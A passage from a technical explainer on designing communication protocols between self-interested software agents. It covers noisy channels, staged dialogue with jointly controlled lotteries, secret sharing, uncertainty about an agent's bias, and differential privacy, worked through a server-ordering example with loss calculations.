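The rate rises from zero at b = 1/8 toward 25 percent at b = 1/2.

When the bias b is below 1/8, the best code uses three ranges for biases down to 1/18, four down to 1/32, and so on. Every range except the lowest has one reserved label, and the lowest range uses all the rest. The best noise rate is also far smaller, always below 1 percent. At b = 1/10, the channel matches the optimal relay's rate of 1 in 126 and its gain of less than 3 percent.

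Blume and colleagues break that small gain into three parts. The noise makes the supplier's agent report more informative ranges, which by itself would cut the loss from 0.0308 to 0.0280. The messages that the channel replaces raise the loss to 0.0285. The buyer's agent also can't tell a genuine low report from a replacement, which raises the loss again to 0.0300. These two increases cancel more than two thirds of the initial reduction.

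### Rounding, accidental errors and training noise

Several common practices look like added noise but work differently. Rounding every figure to the nearest hundred, for example, is coarsening. The sender can predict the rounded figure, so rounding adds nothing to plain talk.

Blurred measurements can also help when messages take effort to send, but for a different reason. Si and Zhou (2026), in *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling*, study an applicant who makes an effort to look qualified and a principal who sees that effort with some random error. The same effort is easier for qualified applicants. When the measurement is already precise, making it more precise worsens screening, because more unqualified applicants make the effort when they can be surer it will lead to approval. Si and Zhou point out that noise in cheap talk works by softening a conflict over the action, whereas their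 applicants always want approval. In their model, a principal that commits to an approval standard in advance always gains from precision. So a company with good reason to blur its entrance tests can't infer that it should also blur messages its agents can send without effort.

Claude Shannon's 1948 information theory treats accidental transmission errors as an obstacle to overcome with codes. In *Nash Codes for Noisy Channels*, Hernández and von Stengel (2012) bring this problem into game theory by asking which codes are stable when an informed sender and an uninformed receiver want to coordinate over a channel that makes errors. Their agents have to cope with the channel they are given, whereas in noisy talk a designer picks the error rate because the agents' goals differ. Noisy talk stops working if the agents manage to correct the errors.

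Researchers also add noise while training agents, usually to make their messages more robust. In *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication* (Vital, Sardinha and Melo, 2025), one agent describes an image in ten symbols and a second agent has to pick that image out of a large set. Both get the same reward. During training, each symbol has a fixed probability of being replaced with an "unknown" marker. When the test channel hid about half the symbols, agents trained at that noise level chose correctly among 1,024 images 82 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for agents trained on a perfect channel. With nothing hidden, both pairs reached 99 percent.

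Vital and colleagues conclude that the first pair had learned to build redundancy into its messages. Redundancy helps agents with a common goal, but it would defeat noise that a designer adds to change a sender's incentives. If a channel drops each word with probability 0.1, a supplier's agent that repeats "high" ten times will fail to get through only once in ten billion messages. The designer therefore has to apply the noise to the message as a whole.

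### Building a noisy channel

For the noise to work in an actual system, both agents must know the error rate. The chance of an error may depend on the message but not on the facts behind it, or the error would carry information. The receiver must be unable to recognize an error, and the sender must be unable to correct one. The noise must also sometimes make a report of high need look like a report of low need. Shifting every figure by up to 50 servers in either direction may not do this, because agents could use only 0 and 1,000 as labels and never confuse them.

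Dropping whole messages is the simplest option, and Blume and colleagues note that it gives the same result as random replacement. The supplier's agent stays silent when the need is below 167 servers and otherwise sends one fixed signal, which the channel loses one time in ten. If nothing has arrived by the deadline, the buyer's agent orders 250.

Ordinary network software undermines this scheme because it numbers messages, confirms delivery and resends whatever went missing. The designer would therefore have to drop the signal before it reaches that software. The buyer's agent could also learn from delivery logs or usage bills that the other side sent something.

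Resending is a particular problem because a supplier's agent with a high need prefers an order of 583 to one of 250. If it can send its signal twice, the chance that the signal is lost falls from 10 percent to 1 percent. Once the buyer's agent adjusts to this, its loss as the receiver rises from 0.0625 to 0.0704, and further copies push it back toward the babbling level of 0.0833. A buyer's agent that responds to silence by asking again gives the supplier's agent the same second chance, so the channel has to close after accepting one signal.

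Random substitution needs more care. If the agents use only the words "low" and "high" and the channel draws replacements evenly from the two, the agents get the outcome in the middle row of the table. If the channel always substitutes "low", they get the best outcome again. A string of random characters won't work as a replacement, because nobody would mistake it for a real message.

Corrupting messages never helps if the buyer's agent can see which ones were corrupted. If each replaced message arrives as an error notice, the buyer's agent orders 500 when it sees the notice and treats every other message as it would without noise. At b = 1/4, those other messages carry no information, so the loss stays at 0.0833 whatever the error rate. At b = 1/10, visible errors in 10 percent of messages would raise the loss from 0.0308 to about 0.0361, because the agents would lose some informative messages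 and the supplier's agent would have no new reason to be candid in the rest.

A builder might also have a language model paraphrase every message. A good paraphrase keeps the meaning, so "we expect a heavy load" still means a high need, and the sender's incentives don't change. A poor one might sometimes turn "high" into "low", which would count as noise. But the builder would have to measure how often this happens, and the rate could vary with the wording. If the paraphrasing model also saw the usage logs, its errors could depend on the need itself, which would violate an assumption of the model of noisy talk.

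A sender with a stake in the outcome won't reliably scramble its own messages, but survey researchers use a form of deliberate scrambling. In an encyclopedia article on mediated talk, Blume and colleagues describe a technique that Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for questions about matters such as drug use or tax evasion. The respondent privately rolls a die to determine whether to answer the sensitive question or a different one, so a "yes" proves nothing about any individual. If respondents value honesty a little, this protection may be enough to make them tell the truth. In a laboratory test that paid subjects a small reward for truthful answers, they were more willing to tell the truth with the scrambling than under direct questioning, though their behavior looked more like partial honesty than full honesty.

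### Objections to adding noise

Noise worsens the problem of multiple equilibria. In the standard model without noise, agents that use a given number of ranges have only one possible outcome. Blume and colleagues show that noise generally creates a continuum of outcomes, because each way of dividing up the labels gives a different one. At b = 1/10, a noise rate of about 10 percent allows equilibria with infinitely many ranges. Babbling also remains an equilibrium. More ranges aren't always better for the receiver, and Blume and colleagues could not work out the best equilibrium for an arbitrary noise rate.

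A designer can remove most of this choice by allowing only one signal. At b = 1/4 or above, the agents then have only one informative equilibrium, in which silence means a low need. Below 1/4, the reverse convention, with a signal for low needs and silence for high ones, is also possible, so the designer has to publish the intended one.

Publishing a code doesn't guarantee that the agents will adopt it. Two agents that chat in ordinary language will tend to send figures such as "about 400" rather than stay silent below 167. The laboratory evidence is somewhat encouraging. Blume and colleagues tried three kinds of labels with their noisy channel: statements about the state, instructions about what to do, and statements that the channel turned into instructions. By the end of the experiment, subjects behaved the same way with all three. But the game had only two states and two messages, and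 the subjects had many rounds to learn.

The noise rate may be hard to control, especially if some messages are more fragile than others, but the designer doesn't have to fix one exact rate for the whole channel. Blume and colleagues also analyze a channel whose error rate varies smoothly from one message to the next. As long as those rates include the best one, the agents can get as close as they like to the optimal relay's outcome. They reserve labels with error rates near the best one for the higher ranges and use all the others for the lowest range. Even if most messages are very unreliable, noise can still improve on plain talk at almost every bias below 1/2, provided that a few messages have a low enough error rate. But the calculation then falls to the agents instead of the designer, because they have to know the error rate of every label and settle on the right ones.

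When the agents already share a goal, added noise only hurts, because their loss over a perfect channel would be zero. Blume and colleagues show that the best the agents can do with noise is use labels so rare that a random replacement almost never matches one. The receiver then recognizes every error, and the loss is ε/12. At an error rate of 10 percent, the loss is 0.0083, because the buyer's agent has to order 500 without any information in one month out of ten. Agents that kept reporting the plain figure would do worse, since the receiver would have to adjust every report toward the average. A designer who adds noise without being sure that the goals differ therefore risks making a working channel worse.

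As with the relay, a good average can hide occasional large errors. If a shortage of 750 servers in the busiest month would take down a hospital's records system, squared error is the wrong measure of loss, and the calculation behind the recommended 10 percent rate no longer applies.

How dangerous the errors are depends on whether the sender tends to overstate or understate. A contractor's agent that tends to overstate how urgently a machine needs repair corresponds to the supplier's agent, so the best noise suppresses some of its urgent reports, including true ones. An agent that tends to understate urgency would instead send a signal when the repair can wait and stay silent when the machine is close to failing. The channel would lose some of the "can wait" signals, and the owner would treat silence as a warning. Many owners would accept the resulting errors, which would be unnecessary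 inspections rather than missed failures.

For an agent that overstates urgency, the builder could add a separate, reliable line for emergencies. This works only if something deters the agent from using that line for ordinary requests, such as having to pay for an inspection each time it raises an alarm. Without a deterrent, the agent would avoid the noise by sending every report of high urgency over the reliable line.

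## Requiring several rounds of exchange

A relay and a noisy channel both need an outside source of randomness, either a third program or a designer who controls the channel. Krishna and Morgan (2004), in *The art of conversation*, showed that the two agents can produce useful randomness themselves if they talk in stages. As Wolitzky remarks, this is surprising at first, because extra rounds have no obvious purpose in the standard model. The buyer's agent knows nothing that the supplier's agent needs, but it can contribute half of a coin toss that the two agents make together.

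### Two answers with a draw in between

When the supplier wants 100 servers too many (b = 1/10), the protocol works like this:

1. The supplier's agent reports whether the need is below 200 servers ("low") or above ("high").
2. The two agents make a random draw together. Talk continues with probability 5/9 and stops with probability 4/9. The supplier's agent has to give its first answer before it knows the result.
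3. If the first answer was "high" and talk continues, the supplier's agent reports whether the need is below or above 400.

The buyer's agent orders the average need given what it has heard. It orders 100 servers after "low" and 600 after "high" if talk stops. If talk continues, it orders 300 for a need between 200 and 400, and 700 for anything higher.

The supplier's agent has no reason to lie at either stage. When the need is 400, it wants 500, which is equally far from 300 and 700. When the need is 200, it wants 300. Answering "low" brings an order of 100, which misses by 200, for a squared loss of 200² = 40,000. Answering "high" brings exactly 300 if talk continues, but there is a 4/9 chance that talk stops and the order is 600, which misses by 300. The expected loss is then 4/9 × 300² = 40,000, so the agent is indifferent between the two answers. It prefers "low" when the need is lower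 and "high" when it is higher.

When talk continues, the buyer's agent ends up with three ranges and a loss of 0.0193, compared with 0.0308 for a single message. When talk stops, it has only two badly placed ranges and a loss of 0.0433. The weighted average of the two losses is 0.0300, the same as with the best relay.

The orders are quite different from the relay's, but they meet the condition that Goltsman and colleagues derived for the lowest possible loss, because a supplier that sees a need of zero wants 100 servers and gets 100.

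The protocol needs more ranges when the bias is smaller. If the supplier wants only 50 servers more than the need, its agent first reports whether the need is below or above 400. If it is below 400, the agent always then reports whether it is under 100. If it is above 400, talk continues with probability 3/8, and the agent then reports whether the need is under 600. This lowers the loss from 0.01593 to 0.01583, less than 1 percent. Like a relay, staged talk helps little when the agents' goals are already close.

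### Why the sender gives up more at first

If talk always continued, a supplier's agent with a need of 200 would answer "high" and get exactly the order it wants. Every supplier's agent with a need above 100 would do the same, and the protocol would break down. The chance that talk will stop makes "high" a gamble, which the agent can avoid by admitting to a low need. Blume and colleagues describe the protocol as exploiting the sender's aversion to risk, because the sender reveals more in the first round when it can't be sure of a second.

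The agent's aversion to risk comes entirely from the squared loss. At a need of 200, the average order after "high" is 433 servers. If the agent could get 433 for certain, it would exaggerate, because it would miss its target by only 133. It hesitates because a miss of 300 is more than twice as bad as a miss of 133.

Suppose instead that the supplier's loss were proportional to the size of the miss. Keeping the same cuts would then require that talk continue only one time in three, and the buyer's loss would be 0.0353, worse than with a single message. So the designer has to know both the sender's bias and how steeply its losses rise with larger misses. The gamble may not sufficiently deter an agent whose reward is capped or whose owner trained it on a different penalty.

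Errors in the odds matter less. Using a fair coin instead of 5/9 moves the first cut from 200 to about 214, and the loss is still 0.0300 to four decimal places.

### A draw that neither agent controls

Neither agent can be trusted to make the draw, because both have a stake in the result. After "high", the buyer's agent always wants to continue, because its expected loss is 0.0533 if talk stops and 0.0233 if it goes on. The supplier's preference depends on the need. At 250 servers, its agent wants 350 and would rather continue. At 500, it wants 600, which is what it gets if talk stops.

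A jointly controlled lottery solves this. Each agent picks a whole number from 0 to 8 at random, and they send their numbers simultaneously. They add the two numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 9. Talk continues if the remainder is 4 or less, which is five cases out of nine. For example, if the supplier's agent picks 7 and the buyer's agent picks 5, the sum is 12 and the remainder is 3, so talk continues.

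If either agent picks at random, every remainder is equally likely whatever the other does. Neither can then improve its odds by choosing a particular number, so both may as well pick at random. Wolitzky gives a version with numbers up to 99 and remainders modulo 100, and traces the idea to work by Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler in the 1960s. Nine is convenient here because it gives exactly 5/9.

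This method works only if each agent sends its number before seeing the other's. Most software agents take turns, and an agent that sees the other's number first controls the result. A buyer's agent that sees a 7 can reply with 2, get a remainder of 0 and keep talk going every time. The supplier's agent would expect this, so its first answer would carry no risk of ending the talk. If the supplier's agent went second, it could pick whichever result suited it. Either way, the agents would do no better than with plain talk, where the loss is 0.0308 at best.

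Agents that take turns can get the same effect with a cryptographic commitment:

1. Each agent attaches a long random string to its number, computes a fingerprint of the two together (a hash) and sends only the fingerprint.
2. Once both fingerprints and the supplier's first answer have arrived, each agent reveals its number and string.
3. Each agent recomputes the other's fingerprint to make sure that the number hasn't changed.

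Without the random string, an agent could compute the fingerprints of all nine possible numbers and see which one matched.

One loophole remains, because whoever reveals second learns the result first and could refuse to reveal if it dislikes that result. The supplier's agent should therefore go first. If the buyer's agent then refuses, the protocol treats this as a stop, which the buyer's agent never wants. If the supplier's agent refuses, the protocol should use 0 as the supplier's number. It should not treat this refusal as a stop, because a supplier with a need of 500 would then refuse every time.

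A stop also has to be final. After a "high" and a failed draw, both agents would on average do better by continuing, so both have a reason to ignore the result. Allowing one repeat of a failed draw would raise the chance of continuing from 56 to 80 percent. Once the agents adjusted to that, the loss would be 0.0307, eliminating almost all of the gain. In the theory, talk ends because each agent expects the other to treat any further message as uninformative, but a builder would do better to close the channel.

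### How much direct dialogue can achieve

Goltsman and colleagues prove that a dialogue with a fixed number of rounds can match the best relay for biases up to 1/8, but not for biases between 1/8 and 1/2. Above 1/2, no communication helps, with or without a relay.

The dialogue can match the best relay only if a sender in the lowest state always gets its favorite action, b. Goltsman and colleagues show that in a direct conversation the receiver must then take this action for all states up to some cutoff and for none above it. The receiver is willing to choose b only if those states average b, so the cutoff must be 2b.

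A sender just below the cut wants an action of almost 3b. If it is honest, the receiver's action misses that by 2b. If it pretends to be above the cut, the receiver will choose something between 2b and the average of all the higher states, which is 1/2 + b. The top of that range misses 3b by 1/2 − 2b. Honesty is therefore worthwhile only if 2b is no larger than 1/2 − 2b, which means b is at most 1/8.

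With b = 1/4, for instance, an order of 250 would have to cover every need up to 500. A supplier that needs nearly 500 wants nearly 750, and by exaggerating it could be sure of an order between 500 and 750. The relay avoids this problem by sometimes recommending 250 when the need is high, which lets the low range shrink to 167. This works only because the buyer's agent doesn't see the report, whereas in a direct conversation both agents see every message.

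Dialogue can still help somewhat when b is above 1/8. Krishna and Morgan found a second protocol for this region, and *Straight Talk* (Chen, Goltsman and colleagues, 2017) extends it. At b = 1/4, using cutoffs from one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the supplier's agent first reports whether the need is between 78 and 970 servers. If it is, the buyer's agent orders 524 and the conversation ends. If it isn't, a random draw ends the conversation 54 percent of the time, and the buyer's agent, knowing only that the need is below 78 or above 970, orders 302. If the conversation continues, the supplier's agent reveals whether the need is low or high, and the buyer's agent orders 39 or 985 accordingly.

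A supplier with a very low need accepts this because it might be mistaken for one with a very high need. If a supplier needs 30, its agent wants 280, so an order of 302 is close to ideal. The agent of a supplier that needs 1,000 gambles on getting 985.

The buyer's loss is about 0.070, so the dialogue achieves roughly two thirds of the improvement the best relay would bring. But more than half the time, a buyer that needs 1,000 servers gets only 302, whereas with the relay it gets 250 one time in ten. Losing one message in ten would also be simpler than the dialogue and give a lower average loss. The dialogue is therefore attractive mainly when nobody can control the channel and the buyer can tolerate large shortfalls.

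| Receiver's loss | b = 1/10 | b = 1/4 | b = 2/5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message | 0.0308 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |
| Two-stage dialogue | 0.0300 | about 0.070 | no known gain |
| Best relay | 0.0300 | 0.0625 | 0.0800 |

The second protocol stops working at a bias of 1/√8, or about 0.354. As the bias rises toward that value, the middle range spreads until it covers almost the whole scale. The draw would then have to stop the talk with probability 4b²/(1 − 4b²), which exceeds 1 for any bias above 1/√8. According to Wolitzky's 2024 lecture, nobody knows whether any informative dialogue exists above that bias.

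### Conversations without a fixed length

Chen and colleagues also ask whether more rounds help. In the conversations they study, each stage has two possible messages from the sender and two possible results of the draw, and only one of each lets the conversation continue. For biases between 1/8 and 1/√8, each additional round improves the best conversation of this kind. The payoffs approach a limit, so making the conversation endless produces no sudden jump.

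The improvements can be very small. In Chen and colleagues' three-round example at b = 1/4, the second message singles out needs between 970 and 990, the third reveals whether the need is below 78 or above 990, and the loss stays at about 0.070. They also show that other kinds of conversation exist, but only conjecture that no two-round conversation does better than Krishna and Morgan's. Goltsman and colleagues could not rule out that a conversation without a preset limit matches the best relay at these biases.

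*Long Cheap Talk* (Aumann and Hart, 2003) describes every equilibrium payoff that two agents can reach by talking as long as they like, when one is better informed and the game has finitely many states and actions. It is enough to consider conversations that alternate between a message from the informed agent and a jointly controlled lottery. The description is geometric and hard to use, and *The Value of Mediation in Long Cheap Talk* (Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2023) notes that it doesn't provide an algorithm for deciding whether a relay would improve on talk in a given game.

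Arieli and colleagues show that if the receiver has only two possible actions, such as accepting or rejecting a contract, a relay can't give either agent a higher payoff than unlimited direct talk. It can still do much more than direct talk for a third party that cares about the decision, such as a regulator or the owner of a marketplace. With three actions, both agents gain from a relay in some games.

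So a builder with a yes-or-no decision can, in principle, leave out the relay. But the result compares the relay with the best equilibrium of a conversation that has no limit on its length, and two agents with a deadline may not get close to that equilibrium.

### Replacing the relay with a protocol

When more agents are involved, they can sometimes do the relay's job among themselves. The basic tool is secret sharing. To share the number 400, an agent picks a random number, gives it to one program, and gives a second program the difference between 400 and that number, with both calculated modulo some large number. Neither piece alone reveals anything about the number being shared. The programs can still use the pieces to do the relay's computation, including its random choices, and send the results to the buyer's agent. Only the buyer's agent can combine these results into a recommendation.

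Elchanan Ben-Porath showed that players can imitate a relay through talk if they have a way to punish anyone who departs from the protocol. Ittai Abraham, Danny Dolev, Ivan Geffner and Joseph Halpern extended this work to groups in which some players may collude, and to networks with no guarantee of when messages arrive. Arieli and colleagues infer from this work that, in games with informed senders, a relay adds nothing to unlimited talk if there are at least three senders, or two and a usable punishment.

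How many agents a protocol needs depends on what it has to do. *Achieving Irrational Correlated Equilibria without Mediator* (Wang, 2025) gives a protocol for at least five agents that can reproduce any probabilities a relay might use. Three agents encrypt the possible recommendations, and two others draw one at random and deliver it without being able to read it. Earlier protocols could handle only probabilities that are exact fractions, though a builder could round other probabilities to nearby fractions.

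These results still require trust. They assume that the channels are private, that nobody can impersonate anyone else on them, and that only a limited number of participants collude. The server example has only two agents, so the builder would have to add other programs and make sure that they don't collude.

The theorem about biases above 1/8 is an obstacle when there are only two agents, but it assumes that any agent can work out everything its messages logically imply. Cryptography relies on some calculations being too long for any real computer. If the agents can't complete those calculations, they can jointly compute a random result that only one of them sees, and in principle they could apply the 10 percent replacement rule this way. Both would have to run the code exactly, and the supplier's agent would have to prove that it had done so without revealing its report.

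### Follow-up questions and debate

Letting a buyer's agent ask follow-up questions does not reproduce Krishna and Morgan's protocol. If the buyer's agent always responds to "high" by asking whether the need is above 400, the supplier's agent can count on the question, which removes the risk that made the first answer informative. According to a research-grant database, Grantome, in its summary of a project on expert advice, back-and-forth communication often adds no information, even when the decision maker has some of its own. The project also examined whether face-to-face meetings are better than e-mail. In the standard model they can be, because people in a meeting can speak simultaneously.

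Follow-up questions can help for reasons outside the standard model. The receiver may, for instance, know something the sender can't predict, be able to check some of the answers, or control what the sender learns. In Ivanov (2015), *Dynamic Information Revelation in Cheap Talk*, the receiver chooses a test at each stage, the sender alone sees the result and reports it, and the receiver picks the next test. A suitable sequence of tests keeps the sender honest because at each stage the sender knows too little to profit from a lie. A buyer's agent could do this only if it controlled access to the supplier's logs and released them in stages.

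Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge rewards the one with the more convincing case. Each gains by exposing the other's errors, and the judge needs to examine only the points they still dispute. Cheap-talk theory partly supports this use of rivalry. In *A Model of Expertise* (1999), Krishna and Morgan found that consulting two experts is always better than consulting one if their biases point in opposite directions. But they also found that two extremists are of no use, so opposition alone isn't enough when the receiver can't check what they say.

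The recent evidence for debate comes from settings where judges can check claims. In a 2025 experiment by Salman Rahman and colleagues, people judged disputed claims about COVID-19 more accurately after two AI advisers had argued opposite sides than after hearing from a single adviser. The judges could weigh each side's evidence, whereas a buyer's agent has no way to assess a bare claim about need. In the same year, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras addressed the problem that a dishonest debater can split a false argument into so many steps that its opponent can't feasibly find the faulty one. Their protocol lets an honest debater win with about as much computation as its opponent uses, but the proof requires that small errors in judging individual steps don't change the final answer much.

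## Designing when the agents' goals are not known

The relay, the noisy channel and the staged dialogue all depend on how many more servers the supplier wants to sell than the buyer needs, a number the buyer rarely knows. The worked examples assumed it was exactly 100 or 250. In practice it depends on the supplier's margins, its idle capacity and its fear of losing the customer, and the supplier's agent has little reason to be candid about any of these.

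### Where the bias enters

If the supplier actually wants 350 more servers than are needed, the relay's rule for b = 1/4 no longer meets the truth-telling constraint. When the need is 100, the supplier's agent wants an order of 450. That is closer to the high recommendation of 583 than to the low one of 250, so the agent reports a high need.

The best noise rate also changes with the bias, from about 2 percent at b = 0.15 to 17 percent at b = 0.35. The questions and the odds of continuing in the staged dialogue change with the bias too, as does the cap in capped discretion.

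The buyer's agent also uses the bias b each time it interprets a message. The dividing line that the supplier's agent draws moves with b, and its position determines what the buyer's agent can infer about the need from "high" or from silence.

### A channel set for the wrong bias

Suppose the designer believes that b = 1/4. The channel loses one signal in ten, and the buyer's agent orders 583 servers when a signal arrives and 250 when none does. The supplier's agent knows its own bias and both order sizes. It sends a signal whenever the order it wants is above 417, the midpoint of the two sizes, so its dividing line is at 417 servers minus its true bias.

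| True bias | Loss if the buyer's agent assumes 1/4 | Loss if both agents adjust to the true bias | Loss if the noise rate is also right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.0505 | 0.0455 | 0.0425 |
| 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| 0.35 | 0.0805 | 0.0763 | 0.0758 |
| 0.45 | 0.0958 | 0.0827 | 0.0825 |

Without communication the loss is 0.0833, so a buyer's agent that wrongly assumes a bias of 1/4 would do better to ignore the channel once the true bias exceeds about 0.36. At a true bias of 0.45, the supplier's agent sends the signal every month, so the signal carries no information about the need, but the buyer's agent still orders 583 whenever it arrives.

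Drawing the wrong inference from silence increases the loss more than using the wrong noise rate. At a true bias of 0.35, the supplier's agent stays silent only when the need is below 67 servers. Silence therefore usually means that the channel lost a signal, so an order of 250 in response is too low. If both agents adjust to the true bias, the orders become 313 and 538, the threshold for silence rises to 75, and the loss falls by 0.0042. Correcting the noise rate as well, from 10 to 17 percent, reduces the loss by only another 0.0005.

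At a true bias of 0.15, the two mistakes are closer in size, at 0.0050 for the inference and 0.0030 for the noise. Adding the noise is worse here than adding none, because plain talk would give a loss of 0.0433.

The buyer's agent can correct its inference without knowing b. If it learns the real need at the end of each month, it can average the needs that followed a signal and, separately, those that followed silence, then order the matching average each month. The supplier's agent will respond by moving its line between signaling and staying silent, so the averages will take time to settle. Still, a builder who can do only one of the two should give the buyer's agent this feedback rather than fine-tune the noise.

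Misplaced trust does not always harm the buyer's agent. If the agents use the two-stage dialogue for b = 0.1 when the true bias is 0.15, and the buyer's agent doesn't know this, its loss is 0.0369. That is below the 0.0425 that the best relay could achieve with a buyer's agent that drew correct inferences. Because the buyer's agent doesn't discount the reports, it behaves as if it had committed to the orders in advance, and commitment helps when the bias is small. With the same trust, its loss is 0.0994 when the true bias is 0.45.

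Capped discretion still works well when the builder is moderately wrong about the bias. A cap of 750 servers, which is right for b = 1/4, gives losses of 0.0198, 0.0417, 0.0685 and 0.0963 at the four biases in the table. If the builder can bind the buyer, these losses are lower than the noisy channel's at every bias except the highest.

### When only the sender knows its bias

So far the buyer's agent has held a single wrong belief, but it might instead know that several biases are possible and weigh them by their probability. Morgan and Stocken (2003), in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, study investors who can't tell whether an analyst wants to inform them or to push a stock. They find that any such uncertainty makes full revelation impossible, even when the analyst is honest. Under certain conditions, an analyst whose interests match the investors' can credibly report bad news but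 never good news. Investors can believe a bad report because an analyst who wants to push the stock has no reason to issue one, but that analyst would issue the same good reports as an honest one. The model's equilibria include coarse ratings like those brokerages use.

Li and Madarász (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, find that requiring the sender to disclose its bias leaves both sides worse off in many cases, because hiding the bias lets the more biased sender communicate more precisely.

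An example in the standard model shows how. Suppose the supplier's bias is 0.1 or 0.2 with equal probability. If the buyer's agent knows which, a supplier with the lower bias divides the scale at 300 servers and one with the higher bias at 100. If only the supplier's agent knows, the buyer's agent must respond to both in the same way, ordering 108 or 601 servers depending on the message. The dividing lines then move to 255 for the lower bias and 155 for the higher. The buyer's loss rises from 0.0308 to 0.0365 when the supplier has the lower bias, but falls from 0.0608 to 0.0513 when it has the higher one. On average, the loss falls from 0.0458 to 0.0439.

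This hurts the supplier with the lower bias, because the buyer's agent trusts its reports less than it should. That supplier would like to prove that its bias is only 0.1. If it could, the buyer's agent would infer that any supplier without proof has the higher bias, and a supplier with the higher bias would no longer benefit from hiding it.

Disclosure helps when the possible biases are further apart. If they are 0.1 and 0.3, disclosing the bias lowers the average loss from 0.0595 to 0.0571. A sender with a bias of 0.3 can say nothing useful in plain talk once the buyer's agent knows its bias. Hiding the bias lets the buyer's agent learn a little from this sender, but the agent loses more information from the sender with the lower bias.

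Disclosing an expert's conflict of interest can also hurt when messages are verifiable. In *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (2022), the expert sometimes has no information and so stays silent. A decision maker who knows that the expert favors high actions suspects a silent expert of hiding bad news, and so chooses too low an action when the expert knows nothing. Mandatory disclosure hurts the decision maker when the expert's bias is small.

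People respond to disclosure in ways that these models leave out. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) argues that disclosing a conflict of interest can make matters worse. Daylian Cain's dissertation gives several reasons. Advisers may exaggerate more to offset the discount they expect from the audience, and they may feel entitled to give self-serving advice because they have warned the audience. The audience also doesn't discount the advice enough. But in an experiment in *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts* (Chung and Harbaugh, 2017), biased experts lied even more when the decision maker was unsure whether they were biased.

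*Cheap Talk with Multiple Experts and Uncertain Biases* (Karakoç, 2022) studies two partly informed experts, each of whom may privately be moderately or extremely biased. Consulting one expert can be better than consulting both if the decision maker is worried enough about extremely biased experts.

A relay can deal with a hidden bias by asking the supplier's agent about it. The revelation principle still applies if the supplier's private information includes both the need and the bias, so the best relay asks for both and gives the agent no reason to lie about either. With 20 needs, five biases and 20 possible orders, the linear program is still small, with 2,000 unknowns and 9,900 truth-telling constraints. The designer has to specify how likely each bias is, but doesn't need to know which one the supplier has.

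### Publishing the degree of conflict

Sometimes the sender doesn't know its own bias in advance. The number of extra servers the supplier wants may depend on its idle capacity next month, which neither agent can yet predict. The buyer could commission a forecast and decide how precisely to publish it.

Jain and Roy analyze this decision in the standard model. With squared losses, an agent that knows only its average bias behaves exactly as if that average were its true bias. A public forecast can raise the expected bias after some reports and lower it after others, but the average across reports stays the same. Whether this variation helps depends on how the agents communicate. The following table applies the loss formulas to two equally likely biases.

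| Receiver's loss | Bias is 0.1 or 0.2 | Bias is 0.1 or 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain talk, both agents know the bias | 0.0458 | 0.0571 |
| Plain talk, only the sender knows | 0.0439 | 0.0595 |
| Plain talk, neither agent knows | 0.0433 | 0.0608 |
| Best relay, both agents know | 0.0417 | 0.0500 |
| Best relay, neither agent knows | 0.0425 | 0.0533 |
| Capped discretion, both agents know | 0.0190 | 0.0313 |
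| Capped discretion, neither agent knows | 0.0180 | 0.0293 |

Jain and Roy show that full publication is always optimal with the best relay. The loss under the relay rises steeply with the first units of bias and then levels off, so a mix of small and large biases causes a smaller average loss than a medium bias. With capped discretion, a small bias causes almost no loss and each further unit adds more than the last, so the buyer should publish nothing unless the bias might be large. In that case, it should sometimes announce that the bias is large so that it can tighten the cap.

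Plain talk is more complicated because the number of usable messages falls in steps as the bias grows. The best forecast is often deliberately vague. In Jain and Roy's main example, a company headquarters consults a manager whose bias will be 0.0249 if demand turns out weak and 0.26 if it turns out strong, with an average of 0.08. If headquarters published demand exactly, the manager could distinguish five ranges after weak news and none after strong news. The best forecast produces an expected bias of about 0.027, which allows four ranges, or about 0.146, which allows two. Headquarters' loss is then 0.0243, compared with 0.0259 under exact publication and 0.0273 with no forecast. These figures include the loss from planning with a vaguer forecast. If headquarters could commit to a cap, it would publish nothing and its loss would be 0.0067.

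Jain and Roy show that headquarters can see the exact data, publish only a broad category and still act on everything it knows, because the manager's incentives depend only on what is public. Headquarters has to fix the categories before it sees the data, or its choice of categories would reveal something.

The gains from careful publication are moderate. Jain and Roy calculate that, across a wide range of cases, a partly revealing forecast is best about 38 percent of the time. Forecasts like the one in the example, which reveal neither state fully, reduce the loss by at most about 10 percent compared with the better of full publication and silence.

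### Making each report matter less

If many agents report to the same system, a designer can limit the influence of each report and does not need to know the agents' bias. Differential privacy sets such a limit. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith defined it in 2006 to protect people whose records are in a database, and in 2007 McSherry and Kunal Talwar pointed out that it also weakens the incentive to lie.

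Let M be a rule that turns a list of reports into a random outcome. The rule is γ-differentially private if, for any two lists x and x′ that differ in only one agent's report, and for every set S of outcomes,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^γ · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S].

Suppose an agent's payoff from each outcome lies between 0 and 1. Changing its report multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^γ, so it also multiplies the agent's expected payoff by at most e^γ. Lying therefore gains the agent at most e^γ − 1, which is close to γ when γ is small. This bound holds whatever the agent's bias, the form of its payoff or what it might know about the other reports.

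A cloud platform might collect forecasts from 1,000 customers' agents, each between 0 and 1,000 servers, and use the average to plan how much capacity to build per customer. One report can move the average by at most one server. For γ = 0.05, the platform adds random noise to the average from a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak, with a scale of 1/0.05 = 20 servers. The typical error is about 28 servers, and lying can gain an agent at most 5.1 percent of the distance between its worst and best outcomes.

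The noise matters most when a decision depends on a threshold. Even without noise, one agent can barely move a plain average. But if the platform opens a new data center whenever the average exceeds 600, an agent that knows the other reports might see that its own will determine whether the center opens. With noise, its report can change the probability of opening by at most about 5 percent of that probability.

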